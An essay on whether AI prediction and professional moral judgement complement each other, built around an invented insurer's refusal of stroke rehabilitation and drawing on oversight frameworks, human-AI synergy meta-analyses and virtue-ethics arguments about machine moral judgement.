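# Machine computation and human moral judgement in professional decisions: do they complement each other?

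## The argument and the ways a person can be placed in an automated decision

Human–AI complementarity is the condition in which a person and an AI system have different strengths, so that together they could decide better than either alone. In writing about the professions, this usually means that the machine supplies calculation and prediction while the professional supplies moral judgement, which involves seeing what matters ethically in a case, weighing it and deciding what ought to be done. People who want doctors, judges or caseworkers to stay involved in decisions that software could make by itself often give this complementarity as their reason. Some add a separate reason, that somebody should be responsible for the result.

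In an invented case, a health insurer employs a physician as a medical reviewer to decide whether it will pay for treatments that patients' own doctors request. A hospital doctor requests three weeks of inpatient rehabilitation for a 71-year-old woman who has had a stroke. The insurer's AI system processes her medical record, compares it with tens of thousands of earlier cases and estimates that she has a 62 per cent chance of walking unaided after three months with inpatient rehabilitation, and a 58 per cent chance if a therapist visits her at home. The insurer has configured the system to recommend refusal whenever the expected gain is below five percentage points, so it recommends refusal. A line far down in the nursing notes records that her husband, who would have to lift and wash her at home, has early dementia.

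The reviewer's decision is a professional one, like a judge's sentence or a social worker's decision to take a child into care. It takes expert knowledge, since a layperson could not tell from the record whether 58 per cent is plausible for this kind of stroke. The reviewer has duties to the patient, even though the insurer pays her salary, and to the other members of the scheme, whose premiums pay for the clinic. She has discretion, because the policy promises "medically necessary" care without defining what that means for a woman whose home cannot support her. She is also answerable, since the patient, a court or the licensing board can ask for her reasons. The line about the husband calls for moral judgement because it bears on what the insurer can fairly ask of this household, even though it may hardly change the odds of walking.

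### Four placements of the reviewer

With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has approved or made it. The system shows the reviewer its recommendation and the two percentages, and the request waits. She may sign the refusal within seconds, or she may read the nursing notes, find the line about the husband and approve the three weeks. That approval would be an *override*, a person's decision to reject or reverse what the system recommends or does. If she goes on holiday and nobody replaces her, the patient gets no answer.

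With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The system sends the refusal to the hospital at 10:40 a.m. The reviewer's screen lists several hundred such decisions a day, and she can open and reverse any of them. Whether she opens this one depends on chance, her habits, or *escalation*, in which the system passes a case to a person. The system can escalate cases by a rule, such as every request above a certain cost, or when it estimates that it may be wrong. A gain of four points is close to the threshold of five, so a cautious insurer might have the system escalate this request. A less cautious insurer would not, and the refusal would stand unless the reviewer happened to open it and reversed it.

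With a *human in command*, people decide whether, when and for what purposes the insurer uses the system, but they do not decide each case. The reviewer sits on the committee that allowed the system to handle stroke rehabilitation, kept it away from children's cases and chose the five-point threshold. Her idea of what is fair may have influenced the threshold, but the committee meets every quarter and looks at totals, so nobody on it hears of this patient.

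With a *human out of the loop*, the system decides without any person taking part or watching for a reason to stop it. The patient can appeal the refusal, and a person may hear the appeal, but she must first find the energy to write it three weeks after a stroke.

If the reviewer does nothing, the request waits when she is in the loop, approving each decision, but the system's refusal takes effect when she is on the loop, supervising. Command concerns the use of the system as a whole, so a committee can be in command whether a reviewer approves each request, a reviewer supervises, or nobody looks at individual requests.

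### Where the terms come from

The word "loop" may come from control theory, the engineering of systems that keep measuring their own state and adjusting it towards a target. Classifying machines by the person's place in the loop became familiar in the debate on autonomous weapons. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty distinguished weapons that need a human to start the action, those whose action a human can abort, and those that act with no human involvement. Military writers have since refined the scheme. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then decides to engage, authorising every stage. It also uses the term "over the loop" for an operator who has strategic oversight but less power to intervene than an ordinary supervisor, or less information to act on. That category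 is also useful outside the military, for example to describe a reviewer who is nominally on the loop but whose screen shows only the patient's age and the verdict.

The scheme reached European policy on civilian AI through guidelines written by an independent expert group that the European Commission had set up. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) reports their publication on 8 April 2019. The guidelines offer three approaches to human oversight: in the loop, on the loop and in command. The group defines "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable" (reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*). It defines "on the loop" as the capability to intervene while the system is being designed and to monitor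 it in operation.

The group defined being in the loop as a *capability* to intervene, which is weaker than requiring every decision to wait for approval. An insurer could meet this definition by giving a reviewer a button that the reviewer never presses. The group's definition of being on the loop includes the design stage, so it overlaps with what a committee in command does.

Later writers also use the terms inconsistently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) follows the common usage, in which people in the loop take an active part in the system's operation and people on the loop supervise it, intervening only when necessary. But *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026), on software for planning offices, uses "human in the loop" for a system that performs a task autonomously and escalates exceptions and low-confidence cases, which most others would call "on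 the loop". It calls the arrangement in which the expert stays the main actor "AI in the loop". Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, use "human in the loop" for any design that includes human oversight, intervention and collaboration "at strategic points".

Being "in command" causes the most confusion. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes it as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, at the level of governance. But the paper's example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, which is a person in the loop. The paper proposes matching the three placements to the risk, with people in the loop where real-time judgement can prevent harm and on the loop where periodic intervention is enough. Under this scheme, the reviewer's placement would depend on how serious the insurer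 thinks it is to wrongly refuse a stay in a clinic.

Given all this, anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" has to find out whether the decision actually waits for the person.

### The complementarity claim

The definitions sort arrangements by who can start, stop or change an action. They do not imply that the person brings anything the machine lacks. That claim appears elsewhere, for instance in human-centred AI, a school of design that wants AI systems to extend human abilities and stay under human authority. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook of the field, Xu (2026) writes that placing people in or on the loop advances a joint intelligence by "combining human cognitive flexibility, intuition, and ethical reasoning with AI's computational power". Xu also counts judgement, creativity and empathy among the human strengths, and says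 that the machine compensates for human limitations in memory, attention, data processing and scale. Xu expects a gain in performance "that neither humans nor AI alone can attain", provided that people lead the collaboration and keep the final authority.

Xu makes this claim for both placements together, but describes their benefits differently just before it. People in the loop contribute real-time intervention, ethical judgement and reasoning about context. Supervision brings scale and efficiency while preserving accountability, but Xu does not list ethical judgement among its benefits. In this passage, Xu does not explain how a supervisor's ethical reasoning could affect a decision that she never looks at. Xu does acknowledge more general risks, naming overreliance on AI output and the erosion of human skills among the problems of generative AI.

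### Fitts, Licklider and Weizenbaum

The division of labour behind the claim dates back to at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that addressed the general question of which functions should go to people and which to machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's list of eleven statements. According to the list, people appeared to surpass the machines of the day in six abilities, such as perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to surpass people in five, among them routine work and deductive reasoning, "including computational ability". The list therefore assigns judgement to people and computation to machines, but it does not specify moral judgement.

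Fitts and his colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines", and added that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. They also urged great caution in assuming that people can successfully monitor complex automatic machines and take over when these break down. Their position was more careful than a literal reading of the list, on which a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. De Winter and Dodou recount that later critics objected to the list's two columns, because comparing person and machine item by item treats them as separate and comparable, when designers should be asking how the two work together.

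Licklider (1960), an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, proposed a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. In 1957 he had kept a record of his working hours, with himself as the only subject, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He wanted to hand this work to a computer that answered quickly enough to take part in the thinking. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, carry out the evaluations and deal with very improbable situations when they arose. He contrasted this partnership with "semi-automatic" systems, in which the operators mainly do what engineers failed to automate and are there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

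Licklider was writing about scientific and technical work and some military control, and he gave humans no special ethical role. He also made two concessions that people who repeat his idea tend to leave out. He expected that in many operations the contributions of person and machine would blend so completely that an analyst could hardly separate them. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain in most of the functions then reserved for it. He saw the partnership as an interim arrangement, which he guessed might last ten years or five hundred.

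The moral element is central in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's own sentences back into questions, and he was disturbed that some psychiatrists took the prospect of automated therapy seriously. He distinguished deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement. He held that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if a computer could produce a judge's rulings or a therapist's replies.

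Fitts and Licklider divided work between people and machines by ability, so their division could change as machines improved. Weizenbaum divided it on moral grounds, which would hold however capable machines became. Defenders of the present claim, that people and machines complement each other, assign ethical reasoning to people because people are supposed to be better at it, and often write as if it also belonged to them by right. Only the argument from ability can show that a person and a machine will make better decisions together.

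### The argument step by step

The complementarity argument has four premises that lead to a first conclusion, and a fifth that extends it to supervision.

1. Machines calculate and predict better than people do. The system's 62 and 58 per cent are closer to the truth than the reviewer's own estimates would be.
2. People supply moral judgement that machines lack. The reviewer can see that the husband's dementia matters and how much it should count, and the system cannot.
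3. It is possible to separate the two contributions and recombine them. The system can deliver its estimate without having settled an ethical question on the way, and the reviewer can add her judgement afterwards without spoiling the estimate.
4. A person in the loop really uses that judgement. The reviewer reads, weighs and overrides when she should, and does not simply sign what is on the screen.

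*First conclusion:* the professional and the system together decide better than either would alone.

5. Supervision still lets the judgement reach the decisions. When the reviewer stops approving requests and starts watching a system that acts by itself, her sense of what is fair continues to shape what happens to patients.

*Second conclusion:* complementarity survives the move from approval to supervision.

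The first two premises establish only that people and machines have different strengths. A reviewer and a system could satisfy both premises and still decide badly together, so the argument also needs the third and fourth. Some writers include the fourth in a definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight "meaningful" when a person is actively involved and improves the quality of the decisions, as opposed to when oversight is a procedural formality. This standard is sensible, but whether a given reviewer meets it is still a question of fact.

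The first conclusion is also stronger than it may look, because it requires the reviewer and the system together to do better than either would alone. "Better" also has to cover both halves of the job. If the system's help made the reviewer more accurate about who will walk again but less attentive to who will have to do the lifting, it would be hard to say whether her decisions had improved without first deciding how much each counts.

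The fifth premise depends on the fourth because of the word "still". If the reviewer's judgement never influenced the decisions while she was approving them, supervision has no influence to preserve. Someone could reject the fourth premise but favour supervision because they expect a physician who sees twenty escalated requests a day to think harder about each than one who signs two hundred. That may be right, but it is a different argument, because supervision would have to create the benefit that approval had failed to provide.

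## What complementarity means and how often it is found

The reviewer and the system can decide better together than either would alone only if they make mistakes on different requests and the reviewer is good at telling which of them is right when they disagree. Complementarity is the potential for better decisions, which exists even if nobody uses it.

Synergy and augmentation, by contrast, are results. Synergy means that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Augmentation means that they do better than the person alone, though perhaps worse than the machine alone. An insurer that measures only augmentation can find out whether the system helps its reviewer, but not whether the system would make more accurate decisions without her.

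*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "synergy" in the sense given here, while *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) calls the same result "complementarity".

### Unequal information and unequal capability

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give two reasons why a person and a machine might make mistakes on different cases. One is *information asymmetry*, where they have different facts. A radiologist can talk to the patient, for example, while the AI system has only the scan. The other is *capability asymmetry*, where they have the same facts but process them differently.

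The stroke case could involve both. If the reviewer telephones the hospital and learns that the couple live on the third floor without a lift, she has information that the system lacks. The husband's dementia is in the record that the system processed, so her advantage there is one of capability, because she understands what his dementia means for a woman who needs lifting. The system also has advantages, since it has data on tens of thousands of earlier cases and can compare them all.

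These differences can be smaller than they look. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which is about AI in research, points out that a person's judgements and a machine's may be correlated, because both can draw on the same publications and data or share the same conventions. If the reviewer learned from the same stroke studies that shaped the system's training data, she will tend to misjudge the same patients as the system, so her agreement with it will be weak evidence that either is right.

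### A hundred requests

Suppose the insurer takes 100 past requests for which it knows the right answer, and has the reviewer and the system decide each one separately. Both are right on 60, only the system on 20, only the reviewer on 10, and neither on 10. In total, the system is right on 80 and the reviewer on 70. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 90.

The reviewer has to make this choice herself, without knowing which answer is right. She and the system disagree on 30 requests, and since the insurer either pays or refuses, exactly one of them is right each time. If she picks the right side in *k* of those 30, the pair scores 60 + *k*, so she must pick correctly more than 20 times to beat the system's 80. By tossing a coin she could expect 15 correct picks and a total of 75, which would be augmentation, because it is more than her own 70, without synergy,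 because it is less than the system's 80.

She can also beat 70 by always following the system, which gives the pair a score of 80. Each time she overrides the system when it is right, the pair loses a request, and she has to override it when it is wrong to win one back. She has 20 chances to lose a request this way and only 10 to win one.

The two scores, 80 and 70, do not determine how much potential there is. That depends on how far the errors overlap:

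| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only the system | Only the reviewer | Neither | Perfect chooser | Correct picks needed to beat the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 90 | more than 20 of 30 |
| Complete | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 | impossible |
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 | more than 30 of 50 |

If their errors overlap completely, the reviewer is wrong wherever the system is wrong, so choosing carefully between their answers cannot help. The potential is largest when their errors do not overlap at all, and she then needs to be right in just over 60 per cent of the disagreements, compared with about 67 per cent in the original example.

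Hemmer and colleagues measure potential as the gap between the better partner's score and a perfect score, which is 20 requests in the original example. They divide this gap into an inherent part, here the 10 requests that only the reviewer gets right, and a collaborative part, here the 10 that neither gets right alone and that they could get right only through an exchange. They call the pair's actual gain over the better partner the complementarity effect. In their own illustration, an AI system makes 13 errors in 25 decisions, a person makes 15 and the pair makes 9, so the effect is 4 out of a potential 13, or 31 per cent.

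The perfect chooser can overstate the achievable gain, because some of the requests that only the reviewer got right may have been lucky guesses. A lucky guess adds to the measured potential, but she could not have known at the time to trust herself on that request.

### Two experiments on the sources

Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of unequal information by asking online participants to estimate the prices of 15 houses. Each participant made an estimate, saw a statistical model's estimate and then adjusted their own. The model used the address, the size and the number of rooms, and its average error was $163,080. Participants who had only the same data ended up with an average error of $160,095, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the model. Participants who also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have, reduced the error to $148,009, a statistically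 significant improvement. Without the model's help, even the group with photographs was off by $200,510 on average. A person who is much less accurate than a model can therefore still improve on its estimates if she has information that it lacks.

In the second experiment, 144 participants classified 15 distorted images with help from one of two AI models. Both models got about 27 per cent of the images wrong, but the researchers had trained one of them to do well on images that people find hard. People alone got about 30 per cent wrong. Their error rate fell to 25 per cent with the ordinary model and 15 per cent with the specially trained one. The specially trained model was less accurate over the full set of test images, and the researchers picked 15 on which the two models scored equally. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of a model making different mistakes from people, but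 does not show whether that benefit is worth a loss of accuracy on other images.

Both experiments produced synergy, but the researchers had designed the conditions to make it likely. The participants were laypeople looking at houses and pictures, and none of them had to decide what anyone was owed.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for synergy in 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effect sizes from these experiments using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

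The pooled effect for synergy was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The pooled effect for augmentation was +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), so AI helped people on average. There were signs of publication bias in the augmentation results, which may make that figure too high, but none in the synergy results.

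The results varied a great deal, and much of the variation depended on which partner was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, with a synergy effect of +0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with one study that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. People alone classified bird species correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People alone were right about which hotel reviews were fake 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

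The authors hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the result depended almost entirely on that choice. The hotel reviews fit this explanation. If the errors of people and AI were independent, someone who always knew which to trust would have scored about 88 per cent. But people's own accuracy of 55 per cent was close to chance, so most of the potential gain would have come from lucky guesses that nobody could have identified.

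This finding creates a tension within the complementarity argument, whose first premise is that machines predict better than people do. In these experiments, a person with the final say tended to make results worse when the machine was better at the task than the person. A defender can reply that the premise concerns only prediction, and that the reviewer may still be better at the whole job of deciding who should get treatment. That reply is coherent, but it depends entirely on the reviewer's moral judgement, because on prediction alone she would probably make the results worse.

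Synergy also varied with the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does when she pays or refuses, the effect was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, but this estimate rested on only 34 effect sizes and could not be distinguished from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference to synergy. Only three experiments divided the task beforehand into parts for the person and parts for the machine, as the usual talk of complementary strengths would suggest. Their average effect was positive, but too uncertain to be strong evidence.

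### Evidence from newer systems

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate today's models, and most of the systems they tested were not generative. The losses may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), on human oversight of AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23.

Later evidence does not support that hint. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and used an almost entirely different set of studies. They found an augmentation effect of +0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers, and a synergy effect of −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so the figures do not show that the losses have grown. The synergy estimate rests on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most studies never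 measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrank it to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

AI agents did nearly all the work on this second meta-analysis, from screening abstracts to extracting the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each main stage, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30. The second model agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted figures. The authors call their own checks a sanity check and ask for larger independent ones. The meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so the models that participants used are bound to be older than the best models now available.

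More encouragingly for the complementarity argument, both augmentation and synergy were higher when person and machine divided the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The paper presents such comparisons as exploratory, because experiments that divide the labour may also differ in other ways. If the result holds up, it supports giving the reviewer a question of her own, such as whether the household can cope, rather than asking her to check the system's answer to a question it answers better than she does.

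*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model that compared its own opinion with theirs. Those without it averaged 75 per cent. Those with it averaged 85 per cent if the model gave its opinion first and 82 per cent if the clinician did. The model alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from either, so the trial found augmentation without synergy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial with 50 physicians, published in 2024. Those with a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it, so this trial found neither augmentation nor synergy.

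Other studies have found larger gains for doctors. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent among physicians of intermediate rank and from 59 to 83 per cent among senior ones. Part of the rise could come from seeing the same cases twice. The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians who received a model's standard output, or its list of possible diagnoses, did not do significantly better than physicians without advice.

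Synergy also occurs in medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* covers more than 2,000 written cases, on which groups combining physicians with language models beat individual physicians, single models, and all-physician or all-model groups. This arrangement differs from one in which a reviewer reads a recommendation and then decides. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, observe that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically, but much less well understood when people interact with the AI's output. Combining judgements statistically spares the reviewer from deciding whom to believe, but it also takes away her final say, which people who want a human in the loop are usually trying to protect.

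Berger and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that the results were poor because participants had no chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. Synergy tended to be positive with feedback (+0.12) and negative without it (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider among studies that gave people explanations of the AI's output (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these gaps.

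If the explanation is right, the reviewer is badly placed. When she refuses inpatient rehabilitation, she may eventually learn whether the patient walked, but she never learns whether the patient would have walked after three weeks in the clinic. She also gets no result showing whether the refusal was fair to the husband.

### When a justified override counts as an error

All these studies compare answers with a known truth. That works for birds, fake reviews and diagnoses, where experimenters can establish the answer independently of anybody's values. To score the reviewer in the stroke patient's case, a researcher would need a rule about when treatment should be paid for, and the obvious choice would be the insurer's own threshold of five percentage points. By that rule, refusal is correct. If the reviewer approves the three weeks because of the husband's dementia, the researcher records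 an error and the pair's score goes down, even though the reviewer may fully accept the figures of 62 and 58 per cent.

A few such cases could change the result of a study. Suppose that, in 5 of the 20 requests that only the system got right, the reviewer had approved treatment for a moral reason that the scorer would accept on reflection. If those five are rescored in her favour, she and the system both score 75. With a sixth, she leads by 76 to 74. The study would then class the reviewer as the better partner, with no change in anyone's decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found synergy in experiments where the human was the better partner.

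The correction could also go the other way. A reviewer may feel more sympathy for a family whose doctor writes well, approve their request and sincerely believe this is compassion. A scorer who accepted every override that came with a moral reason would always find the reviewer's moral judgement excellent. Researchers could instead ask a panel to decide which overrides were justified, but then they would be measuring agreement with the panel.

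Vaccaro and colleagues say that using a person or an AI system alone would have been better "if we consider only the performance dimensions the researchers studied". They add that it may be worth including people who prevent rare but very serious errors, even where AI is more accurate on average, and that augmentation is a suitable measure where legal, ethical or safety concerns rule out full automation. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, go further and let people's values override measures of efficiency, for instance when patients want emotional support from a nurse or doctor even though a machine could diagnose them as well or better. Such a preference is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it does not show that the person's decisions are better.

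The experiments did not measure the reviewer's moral judgement, so they cannot show that it is worthless. They do measure how much accuracy is lost by involving her. If she and the system together score 75 where the system alone would score 80, involving her means five fewer correct predictions in every hundred, and each of those errors may leave a patient without a treatment that would have worked. Her moral judgement has to do more good than those errors do harm, and it can do so only if she uses it, which is the argument's fourth premise.

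### Past complementarity as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues, who are philosophers and AI researchers, share several of these doubts about complementarity as a measure. It can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so it cannot help a reviewer decide what to do with the request in front of her. It compares a pair's accuracy only with that of each member alone, so a pair that is right 60 per cent of the time passes if its members are right 55 and 58 per cent of the time on their own. It also leaves out cost, and a good overall score can hide poor results for particular groups of patients.

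They propose to keep complementarity but give it a smaller role, as evidence that a team is reliable. They start from process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Here the process is the reviewer and the system working together under fixed rules. The stroke patient cannot check the prediction about her recovery, but on this view she is justified in accepting it if the process is reliable. A record of the pair doing better than either alone is some evidence of reliability, since it suggests that both contribute something.

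Such a record is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If the system never made a mistake, a reviewer who always deferred to it would be part of a reliable process but could not improve on it. A reviewer and a system could also do better together than either does alone and still be too inaccurate to rely on. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat complementarity as one of several indicators of reliability. Some of the others concern technical performance, such as how stable the results are and how they vary between groups. Others concern scientific standards, such as whether the system predicts the right thing or a poor substitute for it, and the institution's practices, including training, audits and clear responsibility.

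Their examples show that the importance of each of these can vary from case to case. A mathematics student called Jack uses an unreliable chatbot but makes it show its steps and checks them against his textbook. He often catches its mistakes, and it sometimes catches his. Past complementarity is nearly all the evidence there is for trusting their joint answers, and the authors rate the overall reliability as low. In contrast, a forensic examiner who compares voices with an automatic tool usually agrees with it, and working together improves the results only slightly while delaying court cases. The laboratory is still highly reliable because it uses the tool only under tested conditions and has colleagues review the work. The authors therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

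For the predictive half of the reviewer's job, this is better than asking whether the pair did better than either member alone in a single test. It also leaves some room for ethics, because one of the indicators is whether the system's target is appropriate. An insurer that took this seriously would have to ask whether the chance of walking after three months is a fair measure of what rehabilitation does for a household. Other indicators include fairness audits and having somebody accountable for the outcome.

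However, these ethical elements are conditions on a good prediction process, and they do not make a record of accurate predictions evidence of good moral judgement. The framework is based on inferring present reliability from past success, and on a moral question somebody has to decide what counts as success before there can be a record. The insurer might use appeals to decide this. If an independent panel restored treatment in most cases where the reviewer had wanted to override a refusal, that would be some evidence that her sense of fairness is sound, or at least that the panel shares it. But the panel would hear only from patients who appealed, and a woman who is recovering from a stroke and has a husband with dementia at home may well not appeal.

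## Whether moral judgement is something only people can supply

The second premise of the complementarity argument is that people supply moral judgement that machines lack. Moral judgement has several parts, and a machine could have some of them without the others.

*Noticing* means picking out the facts in a case that matter ethically, such as the line in the stroke patient's record about her husband's dementia. *Weighing* means settling how much each of those facts counts, here against a small difference in the chance of walking and against the premiums of the other members. *Deciding* means reaching a conclusion about what to do, which may be to telephone the hospital before doing anything else. *Owning* the decision means standing by it as one's own and minding if it turns out badly. (Whether other people can hold the reviewer to account is a further question, about responsibility.)

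The premise is trivially true of the insurer's system, which only compares a predicted gain with a threshold. But it also has to hold for large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text. The insurer could give one the nursing notes and ask which details bear on whether a refusal would be fair.

### Whether practical wisdom can be written down

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot. They write mainly about armed forces, but say medicine overlaps with their subject. They draw on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from a good person's character rather than rules. Such a person has practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, including when a sound rule should not apply.

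Wood and Rebera give the example of the "naked soldier". A targeting system correctly identifies an enemy combatant, whom the laws of war allow soldiers to attack, but he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A person who sees him may hesitate, and Wood and Rebera argue that no designer could train a system on every factor that might make a person do so. A rule about bathing, for example, would not cover a soldier writing to his mother. The philosopher John McDowell made the general point in *Virtue and Reason* (1979): however carefully someone writes a moral code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. Adding a rule about when to make exceptions would not solve the problem, because that rule would have exceptions too.

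This account of moral rules is plausible, but it is harder to draw conclusions about machines from it. Wood and Rebera call the human abilities "uncodifiable" and add in parentheses that if they were codifiable, engineers could build them into the system and probably would have done so. But their absence from the system is weak evidence that they can't be codified, because companies leave out many things they could easily program. The insurer, for example, could write a rule that sends a request to the reviewer whenever the record mentions a carer with dementia, but may not have done so because reviewers cost money.

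To show that only people have these abilities, Wood and Rebera need a different claim, that a machine cannot do what nobody can codify. Machine learning is a counterexample. Nobody has written down rules that distinguish a 4 from a 9 in everyone's handwriting, but systems trained on labelled examples have read handwritten numbers for decades. Wood and Rebera make the same point themselves when they explain that some systems are opaque partly because they learn patterns from data rather than being given them by people.

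McDowell's observation concerns principles that a person could state and follow. People's failure to state such principles leaves open whether a machine could learn the behaviour from examples. People who think moral judgement is uncodifiable could reply that a trained system is still a code, because it consists of a long list of numbers and instructions for combining them. But then "uncodifiable" would mean that no computation of any length could reproduce what a wise person notices, and McDowell's observation does not support that stronger claim.

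The virtue tradition gives some reason to think a machine could acquire moral judgement, because Aristotle thought that people acquire practical wisdom through experience. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) concludes from this that nobody can preprogram practical wisdom into a machine, so a machine would have to acquire it through machine learning. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) also describes practical wisdom as a skill learned from practice, but finds virtue ethics hard to specify computationally because it rests on a deeply human picture of a good life, shaped by emotions and culture.

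Wood and Rebera stress those emotions, arguing that people become virtuous partly by learning to take pleasure in good actions and to feel ashamed of bad ones. A language model has no such upbringing. Whether it needs one depends on the part of moral judgement in question. It is hard to see how anything could take responsibility for a decision without being able to regret it. But a system might learn to pick out the line about the husband by training on the many texts about illness and care written by people who do feel shame.

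The worry about rare situations is more serious, but it applies to people as well as machines. The reviewer has not met every kind of household either, so she too has to apply what she has learned to cases she has never seen. Whether a machine does this as well as she does is an open question. Wood and Rebera also say that people are extremely good at noticing what matters "whether or not AI systems are capable" of it. If they are right, that is a good reason to employ the reviewer, but it doesn't show that only people can notice what matters.

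### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser similarly argue against autonomous weapons on the grounds that moral judgement cannot be codified. They add another argument, which would hold even if a machine reached every verdict a good person would.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider a soldier who is a sociopath. He kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill, but moral considerations do not move him at all. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting thousands like him. A soldier who kills only lawful targets, but does so out of racial hatred, raises a similar worry. Both men follow the rules without acting for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that machines have the same defect.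 Acting for a reason requires something like a belief that the reason counts in favour of the act, and in their view an AI system has no such attitudes.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the place "where thought becomes practical". A reviewer who judges an insurer's refusal to be unfair will normally feel some motivation to prevent it, but a language model can print "this refusal is unfair" while another part of the insurer's software sends the refusal anyway.

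Matching a good person's moral verdicts is different from understanding why those verdicts are right. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes a number bigger.

The difference matters to the stroke patient only if she wants more than treatment. Suppose the system approves her three weeks because it has learned that reviewers usually approve when a carer is ill. She gets the same bed in the same clinic as she would from a reviewer who sympathised with her husband.

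The difference matters when a case departs from the pattern. A system that has only learned to associate "carer" and "dementia" with approval may refuse a woman whose husband drinks, although the reason for approving is the same, since nobody at home can lift her safely. Someone who understood that reason would approve her too. The insurer can test the system on unfamiliar cases to look for wrong decisions caused by this lack of understanding.

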